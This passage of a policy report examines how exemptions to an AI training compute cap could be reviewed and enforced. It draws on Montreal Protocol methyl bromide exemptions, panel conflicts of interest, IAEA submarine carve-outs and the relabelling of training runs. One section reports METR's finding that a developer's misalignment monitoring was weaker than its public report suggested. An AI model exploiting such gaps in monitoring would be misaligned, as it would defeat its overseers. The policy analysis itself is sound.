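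Counting chips and days is not precise enough to enforce a FLOP budget. If the consortium's chips ran at 50 percent of their rated peak instead of the expected 40, they would perform 3.1×10^24 FLOP in the same 36 days, a quarter more than allowed. Inspectors would also need the training logs, which show how many tokens the model has processed. They could check the logs by rerunning a randomly chosen short stretch of training from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint to see whether the two are close.

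A meter inside each chip would be better. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. No working prototype of a secure meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and a further four years to get them into enough chips. He argues that the realistic standard is equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than equipment that makes it impossible.

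| Condition | What inspectors can check now | What they can't yet establish |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP budget | Chips, days, power and logs at the declared site | An exact count that doesn't rely on the developer's records |
| Pauses | Whether the declared chips have stopped training | Whether a copy is training somewhere else |
| Capability tests | Results on the agreed tests | The absence of abilities the tests don't cover |
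| Custody of weights | Seals, keys, access records and outgoing data | That no secret copy exists |
| Further training | Training at the declared site | Training of a hidden copy, or of another model on its answers |
| Release | Public downloads | Private sharing |

Most of the gaps concern copies of the model outside the declared site. Inspectors can close some of them by being present from the first day of the run, before there is a model to copy, instead of arriving to seal a finished one. They also have to search for undeclared computing centres, which conditions attached to a single approval cannot reveal. Where a condition depends on trusting the developer, reviewers should judge the safety of the request as if the developer might break that condition.

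### An approval for the consortium

Suppose that the consortium trains and tests a model just under the cap, applies again on 1 October and satisfies the reviewers. On 29 January the states approve the run on these terms:

1. **The run.** The consortium may train one model with 50 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens of the molecular data that the reviewers inspected, using 2,000 H100s at the named site. The limit is 2.5×10^24 FLOP, plus 10^23 for repeated steps and test copies.
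2. **The dates.** Permission lapses if training has not begun by 29 April, or if the agency finds before then that the consortium can obtain a model that misses no more than 23 percent of serious side effects. Training must end within 60 days of starting.
3. **A plan to stop.** Before training begins, the consortium files a plan for keeping its predictions up to date without another exemption.
4. **Pauses.** Training stops at 1.5×10^24 and 2×10^24 FLOP for up to three days of tests, and resumes only with the agency's written consent. The agency tests the finished model before anyone uses it.
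5. **The stopping point.** If a model picks the more poisonous molecule in 75 percent or more of 1,000 test pairs, training ends and the agency takes custody of every checkpoint above 10^24 FLOP.
6. **Custody.** The weights stay encrypted at the named site. The agency holds part of the key and limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day.
7. **Further training.** Updates may use no more than 10^22 FLOP in total, and the agency repeats its tests after each one. Nobody may train another model on this model's answers.
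8. **Use and release.** Drug regulators may request predictions for medicines they are reviewing. The consortium may not release the weights or give anyone else a copy.
9. **Reports.** The consortium reports its FLOP count daily during the run, and any overrun, missed pause or security breach within 24 hours. It then files yearly accounts of every copy, update and user for as long as a copy exists.
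10. **Expiry.** Permission to use the model ends two years after training. The states may extend it once, for up to two years, after new tests. When it ends, the consortium deletes its copies under the agency's supervision.

With both pauses at full length, the run would take about 42 days instead of 36. The consortium's larger risk is failing a test on day 22 and having to give up the work done above the cap. It would still have the smaller model it trained to support its application, but according to the consortium's own curve, that model misses about 25 percent of serious side effects. If regulators won't accept the smaller model, the consortium will have spent several million dollars without getting a model it can use. Applicants should know this before they start, and the agency should not relax the stopping point just because the money has already been spent.

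## Keeping the expert panel independent

The health consortium's approval rests on technical judgments, such as how well an existing model would do the job and how good the new one may become at identifying poisons. Most people who can judge such things work for AI companies, have worked for them or would like to. The Montreal Protocol had the same problem with fumigants. Anyone who knows whether a substitute will control root disease in a particular soil has probably made a living by fumigating fields, selling the chemicals or running trials that growers paid for. A committee needs such people to check much of what applicants tell it, but if it is full of them, it may come to serve the industry it reviews, which political scientists call capture.

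### How TEAP and MBTOC get their members

TEAP has 21 members: three co-chairs, the 12 people who chair its technical committees, and six senior experts. MBTOC, one of those committees, has 16 members. UNEP counts more than 150 experts across the panel and its committees. All are unpaid volunteers, although a TEAP member can spend up to half of their working time on panel work.

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, only a government can nominate someone to TEAP, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them. The technical committees' co-chairs can suggest names to governments, and they appoint committee members in consultation with TEAP. Members serve terms of up to four years, with no limit on the number of terms. Nobody may sit on TEAP or a committee while representing a government under the treaty. Members serve as individuals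 and may not take instructions from anyone, including their employers.

Renewable terms preserve experience, but they also let a committee settle into habits and friendships. In June 2004, when governments were arguing over the first methyl bromide exemptions, MBTOC had 39 members. More than half had served for at least five years, and 11 had served for ten or more, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004).

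The treaty's trust fund pays for experts from developing countries to travel to meetings. A 2004 MBTOC meeting cost the fund about $75,000, most of it for travel. Experts from industrialised countries have to find the money themselves, usually from the government, organisation or company they work for. UNEP now reports that some companies will not pay for travel or give staff time off. The employers who still pay may be the ones with the most at stake, so a drop in company funding may not reduce industry influence.

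The Parties tried to improve the committee's membership when they rewrote its procedures in 2004. The text published by the Ozone Secretariat called for 20 to 35 members, about half of them from developing countries, with skills ranging from weed control to agricultural economics. In several fields it gave preference to candidates who had put more than one alternative to methyl bromide into practice. This is a sensible answer to the dilemma, because it favours people who know the industry because they helped it stop using the chemical.

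The rewrite also gave governments more control over the experts. The Parties had to approve the presumptions, the committee's table of the conditions in which alternatives work, and any new proposals in its handbook. A government seeking an exemption could therefore help choose the assumptions the committee would use to judge its request.

### Declaring an interest and stepping aside

In 2004 the Parties postponed deciding what members should have to declare. They later revised the disclosure rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*, then replaced them in 2012 with the current rules in *Decision XXIV/8*. The 2012 decision calls it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict between members' interests and their duties.

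Under these rules, a conflict of interest is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. An interest that only appears to do so also counts, as do the interests of a member's partner and dependants. Every year, members declare their jobs, shares, patents, research grants, advice to governments, and who pays for their participation. They must report any change within 30 days. A member can withhold information to protect commercial secrets or national security, but must then stay out of all discussion of related topics.

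The rules don't treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest. They don't count past interests that can no longer reasonably affect a member's judgment, and they set no fixed waiting period for people who have just left a company. A pending job application counts as an interest, but the possibility of applying later does not.

A member with a conflict of interest may have to step aside, or recuse themselves, from both the discussion and the decision, or only from the decision. A recused member can still answer colleagues' questions, so the committee can use their knowledge without giving them a vote.

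Enforcement looks weaker because, if consultation and mediation fail, three-quarters of the other TEAP members must vote to recuse a colleague. On a panel of 21, that is 15 of the other 20, so six allies can block it. Dismissing a member takes only two-thirds, or 14 votes, although the member can appeal to the Parties. Committee members are easier to recuse because their co-chairs can do it, subject to an appeal to TEAP. The body that advises on conflicts consists of the president of the Parties' bureau and the co-chairs of their working group, who may come from countries with an interest in the outcome.

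Under a 2024 change to the disclosure form for the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), experts promise in advance to recuse themselves from relevant discussions or decisions, as appropriate, if a conflict is established. A panel reviewing training runs should require the same promise from its members before anyone sees an application, when they give up nothing by agreeing.

### What members have declared

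MBTOC members' declarations are public, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* shows a wide range of ties. One co-chair leads a university team that works partly on alternatives to methyl bromide. Draslovka, which makes three fumigants that can replace methyl bromide, employs one of the consulting experts and pays for his participation. A director in Japan's agriculture ministry also advises the Japanese delegation to an international body that sets plant-health standards. Another member is president of a Philippine company that fumigates tobacco and grain.

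None of this is evidence of misconduct, and the companies' interests differ. Draslovka would gain if the committee found its products good enough. The Philippine company might gain or lose, depending on which gases it uses, and the form doesn't list them. Its president names the company near the top of his declaration but states further down that he has no employment or other positions. He may have understood the question differently. A better form would require every member to state whether their employer makes, uses or competes with the substance under review.

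Similar questions for an AI panel would reveal some less obvious conflicts of interest. An expert employed by a chip company might favour a large training run because the company would sell more chips. An expert from a company that sells access to existing models might oppose the same run, because the company would gain customers if the panel found those models good enough.

### Consensus and minority views

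The committees are supposed to write their reports by consensus and to reflect any minority views "appropriately". Their meetings are closed to observers, and only members and people they designate can see drafts. TEAP, the panel above the committees, can add comments to a finished report but can change the text only to make corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. This protects the committee from pressure by TEAP.

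In 1995 the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) reported its disagreements openly. Most members thought the world could halve its production of methyl bromide by 2001. In the minority, some thought production could stop completely and others thought it could fall by only a few percent. Governments learned much more from this than they would have from a compromise figure.

In 2024, when Canada made the last request, MBTOC recorded no minority views and no recusals. UNEP explains that all members could see and discuss the evidence, in person or electronically, but only those who attended the meeting in Ho Chi Minh City in person formed the consensus. TEAP defends meeting in person on the grounds that consensus takes trust, which is hard to build online. But this rule excludes members who can't afford the flight from the final decision.

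Requiring consensus also lets any member delay or soften a conclusion. If nine reviewers want to refuse an application and a tenth disagrees, the nine may weaken their stated reasons to get the report out on time. The published report might show no dissent, and governments would not know how strong the case for refusal had been.

### The charge of capture

*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) argues that private interests and powerful states filled the gaps left by uncertain science. The big CFC producers came to accept a phase-out partly because they could sell the replacements. By 1988 DuPont was patenting ways to make them, and the new chemicals brought returns up to ten times those on CFCs. Methyl bromide producers had no plans to sell a substitute, yet they took part in MBTOC from the beginning.

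Gareau relies on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) for much of what happened next. Manufacturers and many users fought to have the committee's 1994 report conclude that methyl bromide had no alternatives. The report found that less than 10 percent of uses lacked a viable alternative, and its opponents attacked it on release. The leaders of the process told Parson that they had expected the same obstruction from CFC producers in 1989 and had therefore kept them out. The CFC producers did not obstruct the process when they later joined.

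Parson also thought that requiring regular expert assessments was the Protocol's most important achievement. Gareau acknowledges that Parson and most other scholars of the treaty see the technical committees as a main force behind the CFC phase-out, because the committees solved practical problems with the alternatives. An engineer who has already removed CFCs from one factory can tell other factories how to do it, and will be hard to convince that it can't be done.

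The halon committee's record also supports using industry experts. At first its members couldn't agree on a full phase-out of halons and proposed a 60 percent cut, but a few years later they advised governments to refuse every request for new production. Some of its current members work in halon recycling and storage, businesses that benefit when nobody makes new halon.

These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because industry experts sped up the phase-out where their companies could profit from the alternative and slowed it down where their companies could only lose. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, still calls the treaty the most successful global environmental agreement in history. Whoever appoints the panel should ask what each candidate's employer would gain from each possible decision, rather than ban everyone from industry.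 A ban would also have kept out the engineers who proved that CFCs were replaceable.

### Members, information and governments

Industry can influence a review through the experts on the panel, the information they receive, or the governments that vote on their advice. Each route needs a different remedy, so it matters which one most affected the methyl bromide exemptions.

Producers probably did not control MBTOC from the inside. If they had, it should have found few alternatives to methyl bromide, but in 1998 it reported alternatives for 95 percent of uses and no crop that needed the chemical. A year earlier, it had told the Parties that industry was obstructing progress. By June 2004, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat was sorting members' affiliations into categories that included fumigators, academics, regulators and non-governmental organisations, but not manufacturers. However, affiliations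 don't reveal consulting work, and Gareau describes a committee still deeply divided over strawberries.

The amounts that governments approved are less informative than one would hope. These shares come from UNEP's figures:

| Share of requested methyl bromide approved | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | 86% | 91% |
| European Community | 76% | 84% | 56% |
| All industrialised countries | 86% | 86% | 86% |

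The United States did better than the Europeans every year. Political pressure might explain this, or European users might have found it easier to switch. Applicants can also inflate their requests because they expect a cut. Most importantly, the figures show what the Parties approved, not what MBTOC recommended, so a lenient committee could produce the same table as a strict one that governments overruled.

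*Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau, 2017) quotes statements from recordings of the meetings. In November 2003, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Parties that MBTOC's report had found inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. The American delegation warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" at home that let it make progress in international bodies. Four months later, after governments had supplied more evidence and the committee had met again, MBTOC's presenter recommended granting the exemptions and supported a suggestion by the American delegation. A European delegate compared the process to an auction.

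Gareau reads the American warning as a threat to leave the treaty. The quoted words link the exemption to America's future cooperation, but they don't threaten withdrawal. Doniger was campaigning against the request, and new evidence can be a good reason to change a recommendation. Still, the sequence of events suggests that government pressure mattered more than the presence of industry experts on the committee.

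Growers also had influence over the information. The American case drew on a market disruption study by economists at the University of California, Davis, with financial support from the California Strawberry Commission. The study predicted harm to some growers and a loss of market share to competing regions. Other economists expected the final cost to growers to be a fraction of the nomination's estimates. The economists disagreed about how prices and demand would respond, and about whether to use yields from experimental plots or figures from the nomination. Even an independent reviewer could have reached the wrong answer by accepting the growers' assumptions.

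*Moving away from methyl bromide* (Mayfield and Norman, 2012) later checked the forecasts against several years of declining exemptions in California, and its findings contradicted the industry's earlier claims. Reviewers should routinely check applicants' forecasts against what happened, and an applicant whose last forecast was badly wrong should have to provide better evidence the next time.

A proper test of capture would compare, for every nomination, the amount requested, the amount the experts recommended, any dissent, the amount approved and the members' ties. In 2004 the co-chairs held the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders would struggle to make that comparison for the years with the largest requests. Declarations are now public, but there are no more nominations to compare them with. An AI panel should publish all five pieces of information from its first case.

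### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the Commission's AI Office. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission selects the members, and its 2025 call for applicants offered up to 60 places with renewable two-year terms.

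The Draslovka employee could not sit on a fumigant panel with rules like these. The drawback is that the EU's panel has to manage without the people currently building the largest models. The panel also can't demand a company's data itself, but under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request the information if it gives good reasons. It can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission decides what to do.

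A panel that excludes company staff depends heavily on what companies disclose. That dependence would be a bigger problem for compute cap exemptions than it was for methyl bromide exemptions. An independent scientist could rent a field and test a fumigant, but nobody outside a frontier company can repeat its largest training runs, and a cap would make attempting them illegal.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

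Outside reviewers can learn a lot if they have good access. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

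The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and an agency enforcing a compute cap would have the same concern about leaked training methods. But because of the redactions, readers have to decide how far to trust METR.

Evidence withheld from the public can also change a conclusion. In October, METR reviewed what Anthropic's risk report said about misalignment and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But METR concluded from examples missing from the public version that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The governments voting on an exemption should see such examples, and the agency should decide what to remove from the public version. Reviewers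 should state publicly whether the missing material makes the application look better or worse.

METR relies on companies for access, so a harsh review could make it harder to get access for the next one. It has still published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it. Reviewers under a treaty shouldn't have to take that risk, and a developer that withholds evidence from them should automatically be refused an exemption.

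### The OpenAI dismissals

Reviewers also need to talk to the people who do the work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and it called the violations a "breach of trust". The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

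The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

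Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to punish someone who leaks its secrets, but employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may keep quiet, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

An exemption procedure can reduce ambiguity about what employees may disclose, and to whom, by setting the rules beforehand. The application would name the employees who know the run best, and reviewers could question them, or anyone else on the project, without a manager present. The agency would provide a secure channel and keep a record. An employer could not dismiss an employee for anything they told the reviewers through that channel, but could dismiss them for sending the same material to a journalist or a competitor.

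### Remedies for a compute-cap panel

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | Dependence on an employer for salary and travel | Hopes of a better job later |
| Waiting periods | Loyalty to a recent or future employer | Knowledge that goes out of date |
| Rival assessments | Bias or mistakes in one team | Errors in evidence that both teams use |
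| Published reasons | Unexplained changes of mind | Evidence that has to stay secret |
| Random assignment | Choosing reviewers for their views | Opinions that the whole pool shares |

None of these prevents a government from voting for its own company's application.

Paying reviewers is the easiest step to justify. In 2004 the Ozone Secretariat suggested that the Parties might consider paying for one MBTOC co-chair and a technical assistant to work at least half-time on exemptions. AI experts would cost more. Suppose an agency employed 12 full-time reviewers at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, for a total of $4.8 million a year. The consortium's computing would cost only about $2.5 million at MIRI's price, so charging it the full cost of the reviewers would be unreasonable. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost around a billion dollars at the same price, and half a percent of that would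 pay for the reviewers for a year. Fees should rise with the size of the request, and applicants should pay them whether or not they succeed, so that the agency doesn't earn more by approving more requests.

A waiting period would stop a reviewer from approving a company's run in March and joining the company in June. Two years after leaving the panel seems reasonable, with compensation for people who turn down work because of it. Setting a waiting period for people who move from a company to the panel is harder, because someone who left a frontier company two years ago may not recognise its current methods. People who left more recently could answer reviewers' questions without voting, as recused members can under the Montreal rules. Former employees may also hold shares for years, so their waiting period should start when they sell the shares, even if they left the company long before.

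A rival assessment is most useful when the second team gathers some evidence of its own. If both teams rely on the same test results from the developer, they may agree because they made the same mistake. For the consortium, one team could review the submitted results while the other ran new tests on the smaller models. The teams would write their conclusions before comparing them and publish any remaining disagreement. This is expensive, so the agency might reserve it for the largest requests and a random sample of the others.

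Reviewers should publish their reasons even when they can't publish all the evidence. If they recommend refusal in the interim report and approval 30 days later, they should explain what changed their minds. MBTOC's apparent change of position between November 2003 and March 2004 would be much easier to judge if the committee had published such an explanation for each use.

Random assignment makes it harder to pick friendly reviewers, but its value depends on how they vote. Suppose that the agency has 40 qualified experts, after removing everyone with a declared tie to the applicant, and draws five of them. Suppose also that eight of the 40 have ties they haven't declared. The chance of drawing at least one of those eight is

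1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 69 percent

but the chance that they make up a majority of the five is under 5 percent. If the reviewers have to reach consensus, one person with a hidden tie may be enough to weaken a refusal, and more than two-thirds of panels would include such a person. If they vote, that person can write a dissent but can't stop the other four from recommending refusal. The panel should therefore vote, require four of the five to recommend an approval, and publish each reviewer's position with the reasons for it.

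## Uses placed outside review

An expert panel can review only the requests it receives. Fumigators use thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide every year to kill pests in grain, fruit and timber that cross borders. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit this use, and governments don't need the other Parties' permission for it. This categorical exclusion covered about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, when the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) reviewed a single request for 2.85 tonnes.

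### Why quarantine fumigation has no limit

When the Parties brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992, they exempted quarantine and pre-shipment treatments. TEAP (2009) gives their reasons. They knew of no alternatives for many of these treatments, and countries that depended on exporting fumigated goods could have lost those sales. These treatments made up only about a tenth of world methyl bromide consumption. The pests could also do great damage. One estimate put the cost of 79 foreign species to the United States at about $97 billion between 1906 and 1991.

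Case-by-case review would also have been awkward, because a shipper who finds beetles in a cargo can't wait nine months for a decision. The exclusion was therefore sensible in 1992, but the reasons for it could weaken as alternatives appeared, and the Parties set no date for reviewing those reasons.

They also put off defining "quarantine" and "pre-shipment." UNEP's *Decision VII/5*, adopted in 1995, defines quarantine treatments as those that keep out or contain officially controlled pests that an area doesn't yet have, or has only in some places. It defines pre-shipment treatments as those applied directly before export to meet official plant-health or hygiene rules. The Parties later limited these to the 21 days before export. For example, killing khapra beetles in rice bound for a country without them is quarantine. Fumigating wheat against common storage insects because the importing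 country requires pest-free grain is pre-shipment.

The 1995 decision urges governments to avoid methyl bromide wherever possible but doesn't oblige them to. The Parties waited until 1999 to adopt an amendment requiring governments to report their annual use for these purposes.

### Who decides what counts as quarantine

EPA's *Quarantine and Preshipment (QPS) Exemption* describes a system in which users in the United States largely certify for themselves that they qualify. Under EPA's 2003 rule, a fumigator ticks a box on a form and signs it under penalty of law. The owner of the goods writes a letter citing the official requirement for the treatment. Both keep the letter for three years, but neither has to send it to the agency, which receives quarterly sales totals from distributors. Users don't have to show that they lack an alternative. EPA required certificates from foreign buyers because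 it worried that American exports would otherwise create a loophole for ordinary uses abroad.

Public records are too coarse to check these certificates. *Exceptional use* (Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston, 2026) examines data from California, the only state that publishes its pesticide records. Between 2016 and 2022, users there reported 582 tonnes of methyl bromide for fumigation outside agriculture, such as treating cargo, nearly half of it in Los Angeles County. The state publishes only monthly county totals for this category, so nobody can match an amount to a particular warehouse. The figures also depend on users choosing the right category.

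Governments also disagree about what the categories cover. TEAP found three large uses of methyl bromide that some Parties counted as quarantine or pre-shipment and others did not: Vietnamese export coffee, rice and cassava chips from Thailand and Vietnam, and soil in American plant nurseries. According to UNEP, the United States is the only country that treats fumigating nursery soil before planting as quarantine. Canada's nursery on Prince Edward Island had to go through the full critical-use procedure for much the same treatment. A 2009 figure for use in American nurseries is up to 1,476 tonnes, about 500 times Canada's request, and this use had no international review. MBTOC thinks it has since fallen but has no accurate figures.

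The American position has some basis, because the nurseries are meeting official soil-pest rules where the plants are sent. If the plants ended up somewhere without such a rule, EPA also made growers compensate by giving up production rights or destroying an equally harmful amount of an ozone-depleting chemical. Even so, one country needed the Parties' approval for the same kind of treatment that another allowed with a signature.

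### Thirty years without a limit

| Year | Reported quarantine and pre-shipment use |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Under 8,000 tonnes |
| 1999 | 12,425 tonnes |
| 2003 | 12,286 tonnes |
| 2006 | 12,207 tonnes |
| 2023 | 7,968 tonnes |
| 2024 | About 8,000 tonnes |

Reported use in 2024 was about 27 percent below the 1995–2007 average of nearly 11,000 tonnes a year. Production for these purposes was 8,935 tonnes in 2024, up from 8,026 the year before. Meanwhile, reviewed critical uses have fallen to zero.

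The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exclusion. A quarantine treatment has to kill almost every pest, often of several species, and the importing and exporting countries usually have to agree on any change. But TEAP estimated in 2009 that perhaps 80 percent of the methyl bromide in this category was technically replaceable. The obstacles it listed included the low price and plentiful supply of methyl bromide for these uses. It also found that regulations prescribing methyl bromide often stayed in place because there was little incentive to change them. A government that had to justify its use every year would have had one.

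Some governments reduced their use of the gas without one. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wood packaging between 2012 and 2014, but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat treatment. Japan regularly removes pests from its quarantine list, so fewer cargoes need treatment. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by replacing or recapturing the gas, though UNEP notes that part of the reduction came from fumigating logs on arrival in India instead.

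Without recapture equipment, about 79 percent of the methyl bromide escapes, which would be about 6,300 tonnes of the 2024 total, in line with UNEP's estimate of 6,000 to 7,000. Its atmospheric concentration fell as the controlled uses ended, but TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) says the decline has stopped as quarantine and pre-shipment use continues. UNEP expects little further decline unless these emissions, or others from unknown sources, fall. The sea and some plants also release methyl bromide, so the concentration would not reach zero in any case.

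### The 2026 suggestion to narrow the exclusion

In July 2026 TEAP told governments that virtually all pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide, around 3,000 tonnes, had effective alternatives, including heat, cold and other fumigants. It suggested that the Parties consider limiting the exclusion for pre-shipment, but accepted that many countries will probably need methyl bromide for specific quarantine pests in the long term. UNEP raises the possibility of restricting the exclusion to quarantine uses.

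This would be a good change, but quarantine and pre-shipment uses are hard to tell apart. TEAP put pre-shipment at 14 percent of estimated use in 2007, or about 1,200 tonnes. Either pre-shipment use has more than doubled since then or the classification has shifted, and UNEP says that many Parties still confuse the two. If only pre-shipment use were limited, exporters would have a reason to label their treatments as quarantine. An importing country could help them by adding a common insect to its list of quarantine pests. The 1995 definition rules this out for pests that are already widespread there, but the Montreal Protocol has no panel to review the lists. Governments would at least need to report the pest and the cargo along with the tonnage.

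Supply may shrink before the Parties act. The only American producer has said it will stop production at the end of 2026, and India and the United States together make more than three-quarters of the world's output. Producers elsewhere could make up the difference, since the treaty does not limit how much they make for these uses.

### Unexplained emissions in China

Some further methyl bromide emissions may be unrelated to the exclusion. *Unexplained high and persistent methyl bromide emissions in China* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates China's emissions at 9,200 tonnes a year, based on measurements of the gas at ten sites from 2011 to 2020. Known sources, including quarantine fumigation, rice paddies and the burning of crops and wood, accounted for 3,700 tonnes, leaving 5,500 unexplained, plus or minus 1,400. UNEP gives a wider range for the unexplained emissions, roughly 4,000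 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

Hu and colleagues consider three explanations for the gap. Authorities had found illegal production in several provinces, natural sources such as salt marshes might emit more than the sparse measurements suggest, and there may be sources nobody has identified. They don't establish how much each contributes. They had already allowed for quarantine and pre-shipment emissions about twice those implied by China's reports, so under-reporting of that size wouldn't explain the gap.

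### Chemical feedstock and laboratories

The treaty's largest exclusion by weight covers feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories turn entirely into other chemicals. UNEP reports about 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for this purpose in 2024, including process agents, which factories use to aid a reaction. About half of the total was HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also the raw material for non-stick coatings.

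Production for feedstock is more than 200 times the production of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, but a fumigator releases most of the gas, while a chemical plant converts nearly all of its feedstock into other chemicals. Only the feedstock that leaks or remains in the product reaches the atmosphere. UNEP describes this share as minor to insignificant, depending on a plant's equipment.

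A minor share of such a large total can still matter. To compare chemicals, scientists weight each tonne by the damage it does to ozone relative to a tonne of CFC-11. On that scale, the 2024 feedstock came to 630,928 tonnes. Some 6,500 tonnes of methyl bromide emissions, at a weight of 0.6, come to 3,900. The leakage rate at which feedstock would do as much damage is therefore

3,900 ÷ 630,928 ≈ 0.6 percent

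Leakage can be much higher for individual chemicals. TEAP's model of halon 1301 emissions fits the atmospheric measurements if 26 percent of feedstock production escapes. The evidence is less clear for carbon tetrachloride, an old solvent that is still a permitted feedstock. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates emissions there at 7,600 tonnes a year and identifies machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources, but this doesn't prove that the gas came from feedstock. Governments need to measure what leaves a plant, because a report of the tonnage used doesn't show how much escapes.

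The exclusion for laboratories has tighter boundaries. In 1994 the Parties replaced separate nominations for laboratory chemicals with a global exemption. Suppliers must sell the chemicals at high purity, labelled for laboratory use, and in containers smaller than three litres. A factory that wanted ten tonnes of solvent would have to buy and open more than 2,000 containers, so cheating is expensive even though no one reviews individual laboratories. In 1999 the Parties agreed to remove three uses from the exemption starting in 2002, including the development of fingerprints.

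### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons but not from having nuclear-powered submarines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of these countries' nuclear material through inspections called safeguards. A navy can't easily let inspectors into a submarine, so paragraph 14 of the agency's 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives.

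The state has to notify the agency and promise not to use the material in weapons. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers timing and reporting. The agency has no power to approve the military activity or learn its secrets, and the state doesn't have to show that it needs a submarine.

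For half a century no country used the provision. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but cancelled it in 1989. The first serious test began in 2021 with AUKUS, under which the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and outside analysts estimate that one American submarine carries several hundred kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Australia has said it will receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

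Brazil opened talks with the agency in 2022 about fuel for its own submarine, under a similar clause in a safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina. The fuel will be low-enriched and much less useful for weapons. But Brazil makes the fuel itself, so inspectors would have to follow material from plants they monitor to a use they can't see, and back again when the submarine is refuelled.

China argues that paragraph 14 was never meant for weapon-grade material supplied by a nuclear power, and that all the agency's members should have a say. China is a military rival of the three AUKUS countries, but the worry about precedent is reasonable. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors. Accepting an arrangement that seems safe for sealed reactors in Australia would make it harder to refuse the same arrangement to a country with its own enrichment plants.

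### Relabelling a training run

The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. Under a compute cap, categorical exclusions like these would allow training runs of unlimited size unless the drafters added a ceiling. Governments would probably want to add national security to the carve-outs listed in *Article IV* of MIRI's online draft.

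Safety research would be the easiest label to misuse. Most safety evaluations wouldn't need an exclusion, because testing a finished model doesn't train it. The exception is post-training a model to find out what dangerous abilities a thief could bring out, which a small allowance above the post-training limit would cover. Training a larger model from scratch for safety research should go through review, because the developer could sell the same model it claims to be studying, and notification would only record the stated purpose.

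An exclusion for medical uses would be easy to exploit. A company could train a general-purpose language model, sell it to hospitals and call it medical technology. The exclusion would have to depend on something inspectors can check, such as a list of permitted training data that includes molecular structures and medical scans but no general text. Advance notice of a training run would then be useful, because inspectors could sample the data before the run starts.

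A compute ceiling would help too, if it applied to a model's total training compute rather than to each run. Suppose medical runs may use up to 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. A developer could train a model up to that ceiling, register a second medical run that starts from the finished model, and repeat. After ten runs the model would have used 3×10^25 FLOP in total without any run breaking the rules. The total counted against the ceiling should therefore include all the compute that went into earlier versions of the model.

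Self-driving vehicles have a clearer boundary, since a driving model takes in camera and sensor data and puts out steering and braking. Relabelling would be difficult if the exclusion covered only models of that kind. But some developers now start from general models. Waymo's research system EMMA, published in 2024, builds on Google's Gemini, and an exclusion that covered the whole of such a system would cover the language model inside it. The industry may not need an exclusion anyway. A car's computer has to run the model in real time, which limits its size. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of driving data would take

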